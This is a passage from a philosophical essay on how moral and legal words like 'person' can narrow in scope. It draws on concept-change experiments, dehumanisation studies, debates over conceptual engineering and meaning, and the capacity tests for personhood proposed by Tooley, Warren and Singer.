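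Even a record of participation is weak evidence if it comes from only a few places. Women apparently voted at Trois-Rivières in 1820, but in 1828 a returning officer in the city of Quebec refused women's votes. The Privy Council regarded such episodes as exceptional. One district's practice may have been a local custom or a mistake, whereas Curtis could point to the constitutions of five states. In 1849 the Province of Canada passed a law declaring that no woman "is or shall be entitled to vote". The word "is" implies that the exclusion was already in force, although some women had voted within living memory.

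The two cases show that a court can exclude or admit people without changing a word of the legal text. We can't infer from them how often this happens or whether exclusion is more common, because they are a poor sample: both are famous because the stakes were high and the judges disagreed in writing. To estimate a rate, a researcher could take every reported ruling on the scope of "person" in one country over a fixed period and check who had the right before each ruling. This would still miss refusals like the returning officer's in 1828, most of which never reach a court.

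## Shifts in everyday judgement that nobody decides on

Taney and the judges in the Canadian case published their reasons, so critics could examine them. Most people who apply a moral or legal word don't write down their reasons. A returning officer decides whether one voter after another qualifies, and his standard may move a little over the years without his noticing, even if he never redefines a word or reinterprets a text.

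A person's judgement can drift without his noticing because general words leave some cases unclear. Suppose a clerk decides which applicants are "capable of managing their own affairs". He can use the same definition every day, but how capable a middling applicant seems may depend on whom he has just seen. After a month of unusually capable applicants, he might turn away a man he would have accepted a month earlier, while sincerely believing he is applying the same test.

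### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, produced a drift of this kind in the laboratory. They called it prevalence-induced concept change because it follows a change in how common something is. In the basic experiment, Harvard students saw 1,000 dots in colours from very purple to very blue, each for half a second, and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". For about half of the students, 50 per cent of the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout, and their judgements hardly changed. For the others, that share fell in steps to 6 per cent, starting after the first 200 dots, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

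The table shows this experiment and three of the six that followed. Each compared a changing share with a stable one.

| What people judged | People | Share of instances, start to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a dot was blue | 21 | 50% to 6% | "Blue" widened |
| Whether a dot was blue | 22 | 6% to 50% | "Blue" narrowed |
| Whether a face belonged to a threatening person | 48 | 50% to 6% | "Threat" widened |
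| Whether to allow a research proposal | 84 | 33% to 4% unethical | People rejected more ambiguous proposals |

The experiment in which blue dots became common comes closest to a loss of scope. By the last 200 trials, people were less likely to call a dot from the middle of the spectrum blue than they had been at the start, although neither the colour of those dots nor the instructions had changed. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient for this shift was −8.13 (95 per cent interval −12.31 to −4.05). When blue dots became rare, the shift ran in the opposite direction, with a coefficient of +12.50 (8.85 to 16.09). The narrowing looks smaller, but the intervals overlap if the signs are ignored, and only about half of the 22 people saw blue dots become more common.

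The size of the effect is hard to judge from the coefficients because they are not percentages. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the version in which blue dots become rare. In their example, 19 per cent of adults aged 18 to 35 identified a particular dot from the purple half as blue in the first 200 trials, and 73 per cent did in the last 200.

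Levari and colleagues used only dots to test what happens when examples of a category become more common. But their experiment on research proposals also shows a narrowing, because participants had to choose between two answers, and each case that one answer lost went to the other. Students played members of an ethics board and decided which proposals to approve. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually make them itch. As clearly unethical proposals became rare and acceptable ones common, the students approved fewer of the ambiguous ones, so the set of proposals they counted as acceptable shrank. This was the only one of the seven experiments about a moral category, and it concerned what researchers may do, not who counts as a person.

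Trying to be consistent did not stop the drift. In one version with 91 students, the researchers asked some of those who saw fewer blue dots to give the same dot the same answer throughout, and offered some of the students they asked a chance to win ten dollars for doing so. The coefficient for the shift was 21.98 without the request, 27.84 with the request alone, and 15.34 with the request and the prize. The request and prize together reduced the shift by about 30 per cent, while the request alone did not reduce it.

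Some shifts of this kind are harmless. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who can't find yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer in a peaceful town should not start to count jaywalking as assault. Personhood is like assault here, because if a being matters for its own sake, its status cannot depend on how many others a judge has seen that week. A judge who accepts one case and later rejects an identical one for this reason has made at least one mistake, though the drift alone doesn't show which decision was wrong.

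### How feedback reverses the effect

Rarity had widened what people called "blue", but psychologists had long known of an opposite effect, in which people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of simulated airport screening in which people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 2 per cent. They also became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon, which Lyu and colleagues liken to a narrower definition of the target.

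Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback affected the results, because the students in the original dots experiments never learned whether an answer was right. They tested 60 people online, each in two rounds of 600 dots. In both rounds, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent after the first 200. In one round, people learned after every dot whether they had answered correctly, with the middle of the spectrum as the boundary. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they did not.

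Feedback could have this effect because the balance of errors changes as blue dots become rarer. Suppose a woman misjudges one dot in ten, whatever its colour. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, she wrongly calls five dots blue and misses five blue ones. If only ten are blue, she wrongly calls nine dots blue and misses one. With feedback, she repeatedly learns that she has called dots blue too readily, so she becomes stricter. Without it, she notices only that she is pressing the "blue" key less often than before, and she may try to compensate.

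A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results. But people who did the round with feedback first kept their strict standard in the next round, and rarity no longer widened the category. People who had received feedback also missed some of the clearest examples once these became rare, whereas in the original dots experiments the shift mainly affected dots in the middle of the spectrum. If a protective word narrowed as the category did under feedback, even beings that plainly qualify could lose its protection.

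There is no definitive list of who counts as a person, but people who apply words like "person" at work do hear about some of their mistakes. A clerk's superiors may reprimand him for each applicant he wrongly accepts, while the people he wrongly refuses never complain. Lyu and colleagues cite a visual search experiment in which false feedback made participants think they had missed more targets than they had. The participants then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. By the same reasoning, hearing only about wrongful acceptances should make the clerk stricter, but this is a guess, since Lyu and colleagues say the effects of incomplete feedback are unknown.

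### What shifts in these experiments

According to range-frequency theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among the items around it. In a simple version, an item's score is the average of the two. In an example with dots numbered from 0 (very purple) to 100 (very blue), people call a dot blue if it scores above 0.5. If all colours are equally common, dot 40 is 40 per cent of the way along the range and bluer than 40 per cent of the dots, so it scores 0.40 and people don't call it blue. If only 6 per cent of dots come from the blue half, dot 40 is bluer than about 75 per cent of them, so its score rises to about 0.58 and people call it blue. If blue dots then become as common as purple ones, its score falls back to 0.40 and people stop calling it blue.

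The theory also predicts that stretching the range of the rare category would prevent the shift. If the rare blue dots included much bluer ones, so that the scale ran to 200, dot 40 would lie only 20 per cent of the way along the range. It would score about 0.48 and stay "not blue". Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that Levari tested this in 2022 and found that stretching the range reduced or eliminated the effect.

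Devine and colleagues used a different model, which one of them, Robert Wilson, had developed. It predicts each answer from the current item, the items before it and the person's own earlier answers. After a run of purple dots, people lean towards calling the next one blue, but they also tend to repeat their last answer, which counteracts this. Half of the 120 participants were 60 or older, and in the dots task they repeated their answers more than the younger half did and shifted less. Their judgements of research proposals showed no statistically significant shift.

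A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025), reports two experiments that reproduced the colour shift. Both range-frequency theory and a model in which people keep adjusting their criterion could predict the shift's size and timing, so the success of one model does not rule out the other. The researchers also asked people to judge how similar colours looked, without naming them. Those judgements changed when 90 per cent of the colours came from one category, so the surrounding items affect how people see a colour as well as what they call it.

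The effect may also depend on what people are judging. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies*, reports that women who saw more and more thin bodies judged average bodies overweight more often. "Normal weight" narrowed as thin bodies became common, much as "blue" narrowed when blue dots became common. Albrecht and Spektor say the effect seems absent from judgements of men's bodies. That is too strong, since the 2024 study they cite found, according to its title, that muscular bodies, but not thin ones, biased young men's judgements. A habit based only on how often people see each body type would not obviously treat muscle and thinness differently, so cultural ideals may play a part.

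Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. When tested on a set with few members of that category, the network correctly identified only 61 per cent of them and favoured the common category, the opposite of what Levari's students did. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. But the network learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, and in Lyu's second experiment, people who had just received feedback did not widen the rare category either. The network's result may therefore reflect how it was trained.

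### Asking whom to include or whom to exclude

How many beings people include in their moral concern can also depend on how they are asked. Laham (2009), in *Expanding the moral circle*, reports three studies in which some people chose which entities to include in the circle of moral concern and others chose which to exclude. Those who chose exclusions ended up with larger circles and later rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment. Circle size statistically accounted for the effect on these ratings.

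One explanation is that people leave a being where it is when they are unsure. Suppose someone sorts 30 beings and is sure that 12 belong in the circle and eight do not, but has no firm view about the other ten. She names 12 if asked whom to include, but removes only eight if asked whom to exclude, which leaves 22. The second circle is nearly twice as large, although her opinion of each being is the same. The Privy Council's burden of proof works like the question about whom to exclude.

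Laham's studies deal directly with moral standing, so they are more relevant to personhood than any experiment with dots. They suggest how a person's moral circle could shrink over time, though they do not show this happening. If an agency replaces a form listing exceptions with one listing those entitled to protection, it may start to leave out doubtful cases even if no official has changed his mind about them. The same effect can also make the circle seem to have shrunk when it has not, for example if one survey asks whom to exclude and another, twenty years later, asks whom to include.

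### Denying status to animals and enemies

People sometimes have a motive to exclude a being from moral concern. In an experiment published in 2010, the psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave participants either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked them about their concern for animals and their view of a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status than those who had eaten nuts. Eating beef also indirectly led participants to attribute to the cow less of the mental life needed for suffering.

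Someone who believes it is wrong to harm beings that can suffer can keep that rule while eating beef if he comes to think that cows suffer little. His criteria stay the same, but the rule covers less because he no longer thinks cows meet them. The experiment gave people either beef or nuts, so the difference in their judgements is hard to attribute to people who care less about animals choosing to eat more meat. It measured those judgements soon after the snack, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts until the next meal. The effect may fade within the hour, but in someone who eats meat every day, it could also return often enough to become a settled opinion.

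In 2015 Nour Kteily and colleagues introduced a measure of dehumanisation called "Ascent", after the popular picture of human evolution as a row of figures from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human. Respondents move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how evolved they consider the average member of a group. In seven studies across three countries, lower ratings predicted hostile attitudes and behaviour towards a group, even after the researchers allowed for ordinary prejudice. Open dehumanisation rose soon after the Boston Marathon bombing and the killing of a British soldier in Woolwich, both in 2013, and was strongly associated with support for torture and violent retaliation.

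People may rarely deny other adults' status explicitly, but some will rate a group as less than fully human when a researcher asks them to use the slider. A respondent who gives a rating of 80 may still call the group's members persons while accepting their torture, which is closer to weakened protection than to narrowing. The association also does not show which came first. People may support torture because they see a group as less human, or they may lower their rating of the group to justify torture they already want.

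### From minutes to generations

In the original experiments, students saw a new dot about every 850 milliseconds, whereas a moral word may take generations to lose part of its scope. Devine and colleagues note that people in ordinary life may make comparable judgements hours, days or months apart. The original effect was smallest for the research proposals, which were about five seconds apart. The longer gap may have weakened the effect, in which case little might remain after a month, but the cause could also be one of the many other differences between ethical proposals and dots. Albrecht and Spektor add that it is unclear whether the shift changes a category permanently or lasts only while the surrounding items stay the same.

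A short-lived shift can change a word's scope over a century only if something preserves it. People might preserve it by learning whom the word covers from earlier decisions. If each generation of clerks becomes slightly stricter and trains the next on its own cases, small shifts could add up. But older clerks and written records could also restore the earlier standard. None of the experiments described here passed one person's judgements on to the next, so they do not show which effect would be stronger.

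Even if the effects last, they can push towards inclusion as well as exclusion. Suppose that clear non-persons arrive and persons become a smaller share of all beings, as in relative narrowing. If people judged beings as they judge dots without feedback, they would become more willing to count a borderline being as a person. With feedback, they would become less willing. A historian who knows only that the scope shrank can always choose the effect that fits, so explaining the change also requires evidence of how often people met each kind of being and how they learned of their mistakes.

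Unlike a dot that people stop calling blue, human beings who lose a status can often appeal, protest or vote, which may stop the shift or at least make others aware of it. Infants, people with advanced dementia and cattle need someone else to object for them.

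## Telling a change of meaning from a correction or a change of belief

Someone who objects when infants or cattle lose protection first has to find out why they lost it. If people now believe that cattle barely feel pain, she can show them evidence of pain. That evidence won't help if people agree that cattle feel pain but no longer think it matters. And if people have changed the meaning of the word that gave cattle protection, they may accept everything she says about cattle and still deny that the rule covers cattle.

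### Three explanations for a shorter list

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors must keep every person alive. The staff used to count ten patients on ventilators as persons but no longer do. They may have changed a factual belief. For instance, they may always have thought that a person is a human being who could wake up, and new scans have convinced them that these ten never will. Or they may have learned nothing new about the patients but changed their view of who qualifies. They used to think that a beating heart was enough and now think it never was. This change is a correction if the new view is right and a mistake if it is wrong. Or the meaning of "person" may have changed. Perhaps the billing office began to use the word for a patient whose insurer has agreed to pay, and the doctors picked up the habit.

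We can separate these explanations by imagining an argument between a retired doctor and a new one. If they agree once both know all the facts about the ten patients, they differed only about the facts. If they still disagree, we can tell each of them how the other uses the word "person". If that ends the argument, they were using the word with two different meanings. If it doesn't, they disagree about who qualifies as a person.

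Mamin, in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, contrasts an argument that ends once the speakers learn each other's definitions with one that doesn't. Someone who says that apples are meat, in the old sense of "meat", has nothing left to argue about with a modern speaker once both learn that the word used to mean food. But two people who disagree about whether same-sex couples can marry will probably still disagree after hearing each other's definitions. Mamin adds that the argument about apples could continue too, if vegetarians campaigned to bring back the old sense of "meat" and butchers resisted. So whether an argument ends depends partly on what people want the word to mean, and people care a great deal about what "person" means.

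### Witches, gods and sacred cows

C. S. Lewis gave a well-known example of a change of belief that looks like moral progress. Gwern's *The Narrowing Circle* reproduces the passage, in which Lewis answers a man who had cited the execution of witches in England as proof that morality varies. Lewis replied that we stopped executing witches because we stopped believing in them. If we thought that some of our neighbours had sold themselves to the devil for powers they were using to kill people or drive them mad, he argued, we would agree that they deserved to die. Giving up the belief may be a great advance in knowledge, but Lewis saw no moral advance in it, just as a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks his house has no mice is not being kind to mice.

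Lewis was probably too confident that we would execute witches if we still believed in them. He was writing when Britain still hanged murderers. It stopped in the 1960s, though people believed in murderers as much as before, and a country that won't execute a poisoner presumably wouldn't execute a witch either. Disbelief in witches and the later rejection of hanging would each be enough to save a supposed witch today, so a single change in treatment can have more than one sufficient explanation.

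Gwern argues that people who believe in an expanding moral circle leave out the cases where it shrank. Ancient societies gave gods, spirits, sacred places and dead ancestors a large part of their moral attention, and modern ones exclude nearly all of them. In Herodotus, the god Pan meets a messenger on the road and complains that the messenger's city neglects him. The city listens to the report and makes amends. Gwern says modern writers count adding groups to the circle as progress but dismiss the groups that were removed by declaring that they don't exist, which assumes the conclusion.

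One reply to Gwern is that people can lose a belief without losing concern. A woman who stops leaving offerings for Pan because she no longer believes he exists has not become indifferent to anybody. Lewis reasoned that people make no moral advance by sparing witches they don't believe in. By the same reasoning, neglecting gods they don't believe in is no moral decline. Gwern could answer that this assumes the modern view of what exists. It does, but any count of excluded beings has to assume some view of what exists, and anyone who thinks the modern view is wrong can argue directly that the gods exist.

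The reply works less well for sacred animals, because cows exist whatever anyone believes about gods. Gwern asks what would happen to India's cows if India abandoned Hinduism. They might well lose their protection, and they would feel the difference. Whether they would also drop out of the moral circle depends on why people had protected them. If people did so only for a god's sake, the cows had protection but no moral status, like a painting that nobody is allowed to damage. If people also cared about the cows themselves, that concern could outlast the religion.

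Gwern's better evidence concerns people who still profess the old beliefs. In Iceland, concern about elves may hold up a construction project, but the project then goes ahead. Japan keeps temples on its sacred sites as long as they support themselves and don't block housing. If believers think that spirits live in a place and build there anyway, they seem to have kept the belief but lost their concern for the spirits. But Gwern also says that most believers don't act as if they believed. If that is right, these people may have changed their beliefs without admitting it.

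Gwern's list also includes fetuses. For anyone who denies that a fetus is human, Gwern treats the acceptance of abortion as a change in the facts about what is human, like the disappearance of witches. That seems wrong, because two people can agree on every fact of embryology and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Their dispute is about who qualifies as a person, and Lewis's witch example does not help to settle it.

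### The dead as a test case

Ancestors are a harder test than gods because everyone agrees that they existed. As evidence that we have excluded them, Gwern cites neglected graves, forgotten names and broken promises. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. Gwern quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins as saying that the college now has one chaplain and no clerks, and says two prayers a year for its founder.

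Wykeham wanted the prayers because he expected to spend time in purgatory, a doctrine that the Church of England rejected in the sixteenth century. If purgatory does not exist, the prayers do nothing for him, and a fellow of the college who skips them need not care about him any less. If the fellows would hire more chaplains once convinced that Wykeham was suffering and that prayer would help, they have lost only the belief, not their concern for him. Nobody can run this experiment, but Dawkins, a fellow of the college and an atheist, admits to "a twinge of guilt" about the neglected prayers, which suggests that some concern for the founder's wishes has outlasted the belief behind them.

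People's wishes about their money after death don't depend on an afterlife. Gwern counts the common law's rule against perpetuities, which limits how long people can tie up property after their deaths, as neglect of the dead. English judges developed the rule from 1682 onwards, when most of them presumably believed that the dead lived on, so a loss of belief does not explain it. Courts still carry out ordinary wills, and the rule protects later generations from control by earlier ones, so it doesn't show that the dead had dropped out of the moral circle either. The dead still count, but the interests of the living can outweigh theirs, which is closer to weakened protection than to narrowing.

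The people who ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint are harder to excuse. They knew they were using human bodies, and they had no stronger reason than wanting a good brown. Many were Christians who would have been appalled to see their own grandparents treated the same way. But if Europeans had never extended their concern to the Egyptian dead, this exclusion was not a narrowing.

Even a sincere change of belief may need further explanation, as the experiment with beef and nuts suggests. If people stopped protecting the excluded beings because of a belief about them, we still have to ask whether that belief came from evidence or convenience.

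### What fixes the scope of a moral word

Suppose that everybody stops calling newborns persons. Whether they have made a mistake or only given the word a new meaning depends on what determines which things a word covers. Sawyer's *The role of concepts in fixing language* contrasts the possibility that a community's use of a word determines this, so that what the word covers changes with the community's beliefs and habits, with the possibility that the world beyond language determines it, so that the word can go on covering the same things while everybody's beliefs change.

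If use fixes the meaning of "person", the word stops covering newborns when people stop applying it to them. A speaker who then says "newborns are not persons" is right, and an objector is wrong, as long as she means by "person" what everyone else means. She can still argue that people ought to return to the old use, or that killing newborns is wrong whatever we call them. But she can't say that her whole society is mistaken about who is a person, which is probably what she wants to say.

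If a property in the world fixes a word's extension, people can be wrong about what the word covers without its extension changing. People used to call whales fish. On this view, "fish" never covered whales, because they lack the property that makes something a fish, so biologists corrected an error and left the extension as it was. Similarly, if "person" refers to a real property and newborns have it, they are still persons even when nobody calls them that. People have come to accept fewer beings as persons, but the word's extension has not narrowed. It is hard to say which property "person" refers to and how we could find out, because there is no agreed way to examine a newborn for personhood as biologists can examine a whale by dissecting it.

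### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged a version of the view that properties in the world fix what moral words refer to. They adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which its people call "water", has a different chemical composition. If a visitor from Earth says that water is H₂O and a local denies it, they are not disagreeing, because each is using "water" to refer to the liquid on their own planet.

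Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to judge one another. They suppose that a property related to good consequences regulates the use of these words on Earth, while a property related to duties regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. If the words refer to whatever regulates their use, the two peoples are talking about different things, like the two people who say "water". Horgan and Timmons thought this was the wrong result, because an Earthling who says it is right to sacrifice one person to save five seems to disagree with a twin who says it is wrong.

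The same problem can arise between generations. Suppose that being born human regulated how our ancestors used "person", and that self-awareness regulates how our descendants use it. If a word refers to whatever regulates its use, the two groups are talking about different things, and a descendant who says that a newborn is not a person does not contradict her ancestors. Yet they seem to disagree, because the ancestors would have tried to stop her from killing it. One can reply that both groups refer to the same property and one group is wrong about it, but then something other than regulation must connect both groups' use of the word to that property. One can also doubt how much our reactions to an imaginary planet prove about language.

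Expressivists, who like Stevenson hold that moral claims express attitudes, can explain the disagreement without assuming that both generations use "person" for the same property. On their view, the word keeps its practical role of marking those whom nobody may kill, and the generations disagree because they have conflicting attitudes towards killing newborns. This explains why the argument matters so much to both sides. But "person" could keep that role even if it came to cover only royalty, so we can't infer from the role how many beings are protected.

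### Whether people are still discussing the same subject

Philosophers who propose better meanings for existing words, which many of them call conceptual engineering, face a related objection from Peter Strawson. When Rudolf Carnap wanted to replace everyday concepts with more exact ones, Strawson compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. A committee that redefines "person" and announces that newborns are not persons faces the same objection, because it has answered a question about its new word but hasn't told parents whether newborns have a claim to protection.

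Herman Cappelen replied in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people can go on discussing the same topic while a word's extension changes. Two people may both call a theory interesting while comparing it with different theories, and we still report that they said the same thing. Sawyer objected that such reports work only if the extensions overlap a good deal. We would not say that a nursery teacher and a basketball coach are discussing the same topic when each calls someone tall. Yet scientists went on discussing atoms after they stopped defining them as indivisible and began defining them as divisible, though nothing can satisfy both definitions. Cappelen also held that successfully re-engineering "person" changes what a person is. Sawyer replied that the two sides would then have no stable subject to share.

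When a moral word narrows, its old and new scopes usually still overlap. If a society goes from counting 90 beings as persons to counting only 80 of them, a historian can naturally report that her great-grandparents believed no person may be killed. Her listeners will accept the report without noticing that the great-grandparents also protected ten beings who no longer count as persons. By Cappelen's test, the topic has probably stayed the same, which makes the loss harder to see.

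According to Mamin, Sally Haslanger allows a concept to change its content and remain the same concept because its overall function has not changed. Haslanger distinguishes such a change from merely understanding the same content in more detail, as when people learn that poverty takes different forms depending on age or place. Mamin doubts that the two are easy to separate. A vet understands what a dog is in more detail than a child does, and for that reason would refuse to call some dog-like animal a dog when the child would call it one. The same doubt applies to anyone who excludes a group from "person" and claims only to have understood the concept better.

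It is also unclear which function of "person" we should preserve. People use the word for beings that we may not kill, but also for beings that can make promises and be blamed for breaking them. A test of self-awareness would suit promises and blame fairly well, but it would remove protection from newborns. Haslanger herself accepts that marriage has different functions in legal, religious and social systems, so an appeal to function may only shift the disagreement to which function matters.

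Sawyer holds that a word has a linguistic meaning, which social practice fixes, and also expresses a concept, which represents an objective property and can stay the same while practice changes. Whether a redefinition is true therefore doesn't depend on whether people accept it. This would let a critic say that her society has changed what "person" means and is also wrong about persons. But the account needs an objective property for the concept to represent. Mamin also thinks it draws too rigid a line between changes that keep the same subject and changes that don't, since people's interests can make even "meat" a shared subject of dispute.

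Mamin proposes instead that the later concept determines what both generations were talking about. We now count rape within marriage as rape, so we can say earlier speakers were talking about the same thing but understood it less well. If we applied this to a narrowing, a society that had stopped counting newborns as persons could say its ancestors had misunderstood personhood. But Mamin means the account only for improvements, and he allows that our present concepts may be imperfect approximations. We would therefore need some other reason to think excluding newborns was an improvement.

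McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, use several questions rather than a single test. They ask whether people can still communicate directly, avoid merely verbal disputes and report what earlier speakers said. They also ask whether the word keeps its content, lets people discuss what mattered in its earlier use, and supports the same inferences. Each is a matter of degree, and how much each counts depends on the interests of the people in the conversation.

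Their example is Peter Railton's proposal to define what is good for someone as, roughly, what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. Suppose people could talk smoothly using the new definition, but it no longer guided their decisions as "good" had. Those who cared most about guidance would say the topic had changed, while those who cared most about communication would disagree. Similarly, a census office might accept any definition of "person" that kept its figures comparable, while a court applying a rule against killing needs to know whom the rule was meant to protect. One worry about this approach is that newborns don't take part in conversations, so their interests count only if a participant cares about them.

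Some philosophers doubt that topic continuity matters at all. They argue that good reasons to adopt a new concept are just as good if the concept changes the topic. This seems right about the reasons, but it also means that proving continuity would not make it acceptable to narrow a word's scope. Continuity matters more when the word appears in a rule, because people's agreement to the rule does not carry over to a new topic.

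### Keeping a concept as it is

Most of this debate is about how to improve concepts, but Lindauer (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering as Concept Preservation*, argues that conceptual engineers often have good reason to preserve existing ones. He is responding to Cappelen's claim that we understand too little about how and why concepts change to revise them deliberately. Lindauer thinks that even if Cappelen is right, we should not give up on the practical side of conceptual engineering, because trying to preserve a concept can still be worthwhile.

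People who can't steer how a word's meaning changes may still be able to prevent a change, because they know what they are trying to keep. They can teach children the old examples, write down which beings the word covers and notice when somebody leaves one out, even if they don't know what makes meanings drift. The old scope may not deserve to survive, though, since preserving Taney's use of "citizen", which excluded Black Americans, would have preserved an injustice.

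### One change under five accounts

Suppose that "person" comes to require self-awareness, which newborns probably lack. The table shows how five accounts would describe the change and what a defender of newborns could say about it. It does not address whether self-awareness is a good criterion.

| Account | What happened | What a defender of newborns can say |
|---|---|---|
| Use fixes scope | Newborns were persons and no longer are | "We should return to the old use" |
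| A property in the world fixes scope | Newborns' status stayed the same, and either the old use or the new one is mistaken | "You are wrong about what a person is" |
| Expressivism | People stopped applying a protective attitude to newborns | "I reject your attitude to newborns" |
| Haslanger's functional account | The concept is the same if it still serves its function | "It no longer protects those it was for" |
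| McPherson and Plunkett | The topic is the same for some purposes and not for others | "For a rule about killing, you have changed the subject" |

On all of these accounts, the newborns have lost the same practical protection, and their defender can still argue for them. The accounts differ over whether, in doing so, she is reporting a fact, making a proposal or taking a stand. None of them implies that the narrower use is justified just because people have adopted it.

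### What would justify a narrowing

The justification people need depends on why the list became shorter. If the hospital's staff have changed a factual belief, they need good evidence that the ten patients can't wake up, preferably from someone who doesn't need the beds. If they have changed their view of who qualifies, more scans won't help. They have to explain what was wrong with the old criterion in terms the retired doctor could follow, then apply the new one to everybody, including patients they would rather keep on the list. A change of meaning justifies nothing by itself. If the billing office wants a word for insured patients, it can invent one, but the hospital still owes the other patients whatever it owed them before.

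The staff could be wrong at any of these points, so they also have to consider how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly excluding a being is 50 times as bad as wrongly including one, and let *p* be the probability that the being qualifies. The expected harm is 50*p* from excluding it and 1 − *p* from including it. Exclusion is then better only if 50*p* < 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be below 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The figure of 50 is made up, and people who reject this sort of weighing will not accept the calculation, but it shows why a narrowing can need much stronger evidence than an ordinary change of mind.

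The ratio will not always favour the longer list, because wrongly including a being can also lead to deaths. In Greek legend, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to satisfy the goddess Artemis. If Artemis did not exist, including her in the moral circle did her no good and led to Iphigenia's death.

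## Capacity tests for personhood and the humans who fail them

Since the 1970s several philosophers have defended tests for personhood much like the self-awareness test that newborns fail, but the distinction between persons and human beings is older. In a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke described a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same being at different times. He considered a human being to be a living body of a certain kind. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, he argued, the result would be the same person as the prince but the same human being as the cobbler.

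Locke wanted to know who should answer for a past act. In *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics*, Matthews (2024) explains that Locke tied accountability to the continuity of consciousness, which could in principle separate from the body. It seems fair to require that someone be self-aware before we blame him for something. But the claim that killing someone is wrong only if he is self-aware needs a further argument, which philosophers supplied in the early 1970s, during the dispute over abortion.

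### The argument from capacities

Michael Tooley argued in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972) that a right to something depends on being able to want it. A being can't want to go on existing as a subject of experiences unless it has some idea of what such a subject is. He concluded that a being has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time and believes that it is such a self. Newborns almost certainly don't meet this condition. Tooley made an exception for people who are temporarily unconscious, because they would want to go on living if they were awake.

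In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973), Mary Anne Warren criticized a popular argument against abortion: it is wrong to kill innocent human beings, fetuses are innocent human beings, so it is wrong to kill fetuses. She objected that "human" changes meaning between the premises. It can mean a member of the species or a member of the moral community, and fetuses are uncontroversially human only in the first sense. She was accusing her opponents of extending protection by equivocation, which a redefinition can also use to remove protection.

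Warren explored what puts a being in the moral community by imagining a space traveller who meets unknown creatures and has to decide how to treat them. She thought he should look for five traits: consciousness, especially the ability to feel pain; reasoning; self-motivated activity; communication on an indefinite range of subjects; and self-awareness. She did not require all five, but held that a being with none of them is certainly not a person.

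Peter Singer's version is an open proposal about usage. Chappell (2011), in *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, quotes him as proposing to use "person" in the sense of "a rational and self-conscious being". The three philosophers differ in detail, but their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being has a person's strong claim not to be killed only if some feature of it justifies that claim.
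2. Membership of a species is a biological fact that does not justify the claim.
3. What justifies it is a mental capacity, such as awareness of oneself over time.
4. Some human beings lack this capacity, and some other animals may have it.
5. So some human beings are not persons, and some other animals may be.

Macklin (1983), in *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, thinks that every definition of "person" in these debates prescribes how the word should be used, and that writers choose among them largely according to their earlier views on questions such as abortion. She distinguishes high standards, which nobody meets before birth and many infants don't meet for months, from low standards, which a fertilised egg can meet. The philosopher Baruch Brody chose electrical activity in the brain as his standard. It starts about six weeks after conception, and its end marks death.

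According to Macklin, Tooley treated "person" as a purely moral term, with no descriptive content, for whatever has a serious right to life. A critic can therefore reject his argument about wanting to live without disputing his definition.

### Who drops out

The table lists the human beings whom a test of reason and self-awareness could exclude.

| Group | Why they may fail | What complicates the verdict |
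|---|---|---|
| Fetuses | No reasoning or idea of a self | Later fetuses may feel pain |
| Newborns | Probably no idea of a self | Most will develop one |
| People with the most severe cognitive disabilities | May never reason or use language | Outsiders may underestimate their abilities |
| People with advanced dementia | Have lost much of their memory and reasoning | Abilities fade unevenly, over years |
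| People with lasting unconsciousness | No awareness | The diagnosis may be wrong |

Chappell says that such tests imply "a sharp contraction of the circle of intuitive moral concern". How sharp it is depends on whether a trait is necessary for personhood or only sufficient. If communication is necessary, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby stopped being a person when a stroke paralysed him and became one again when he learned to signal with an eyelid. Tooley's requirement, taken literally, would exclude David Hume and most Buddhists, who deny that they are continuing selves. If any one of Warren's traits is enough, newborns qualify because they feel pain, but so do mice, and it is hard to find a capacity that all humans have and mice lack.

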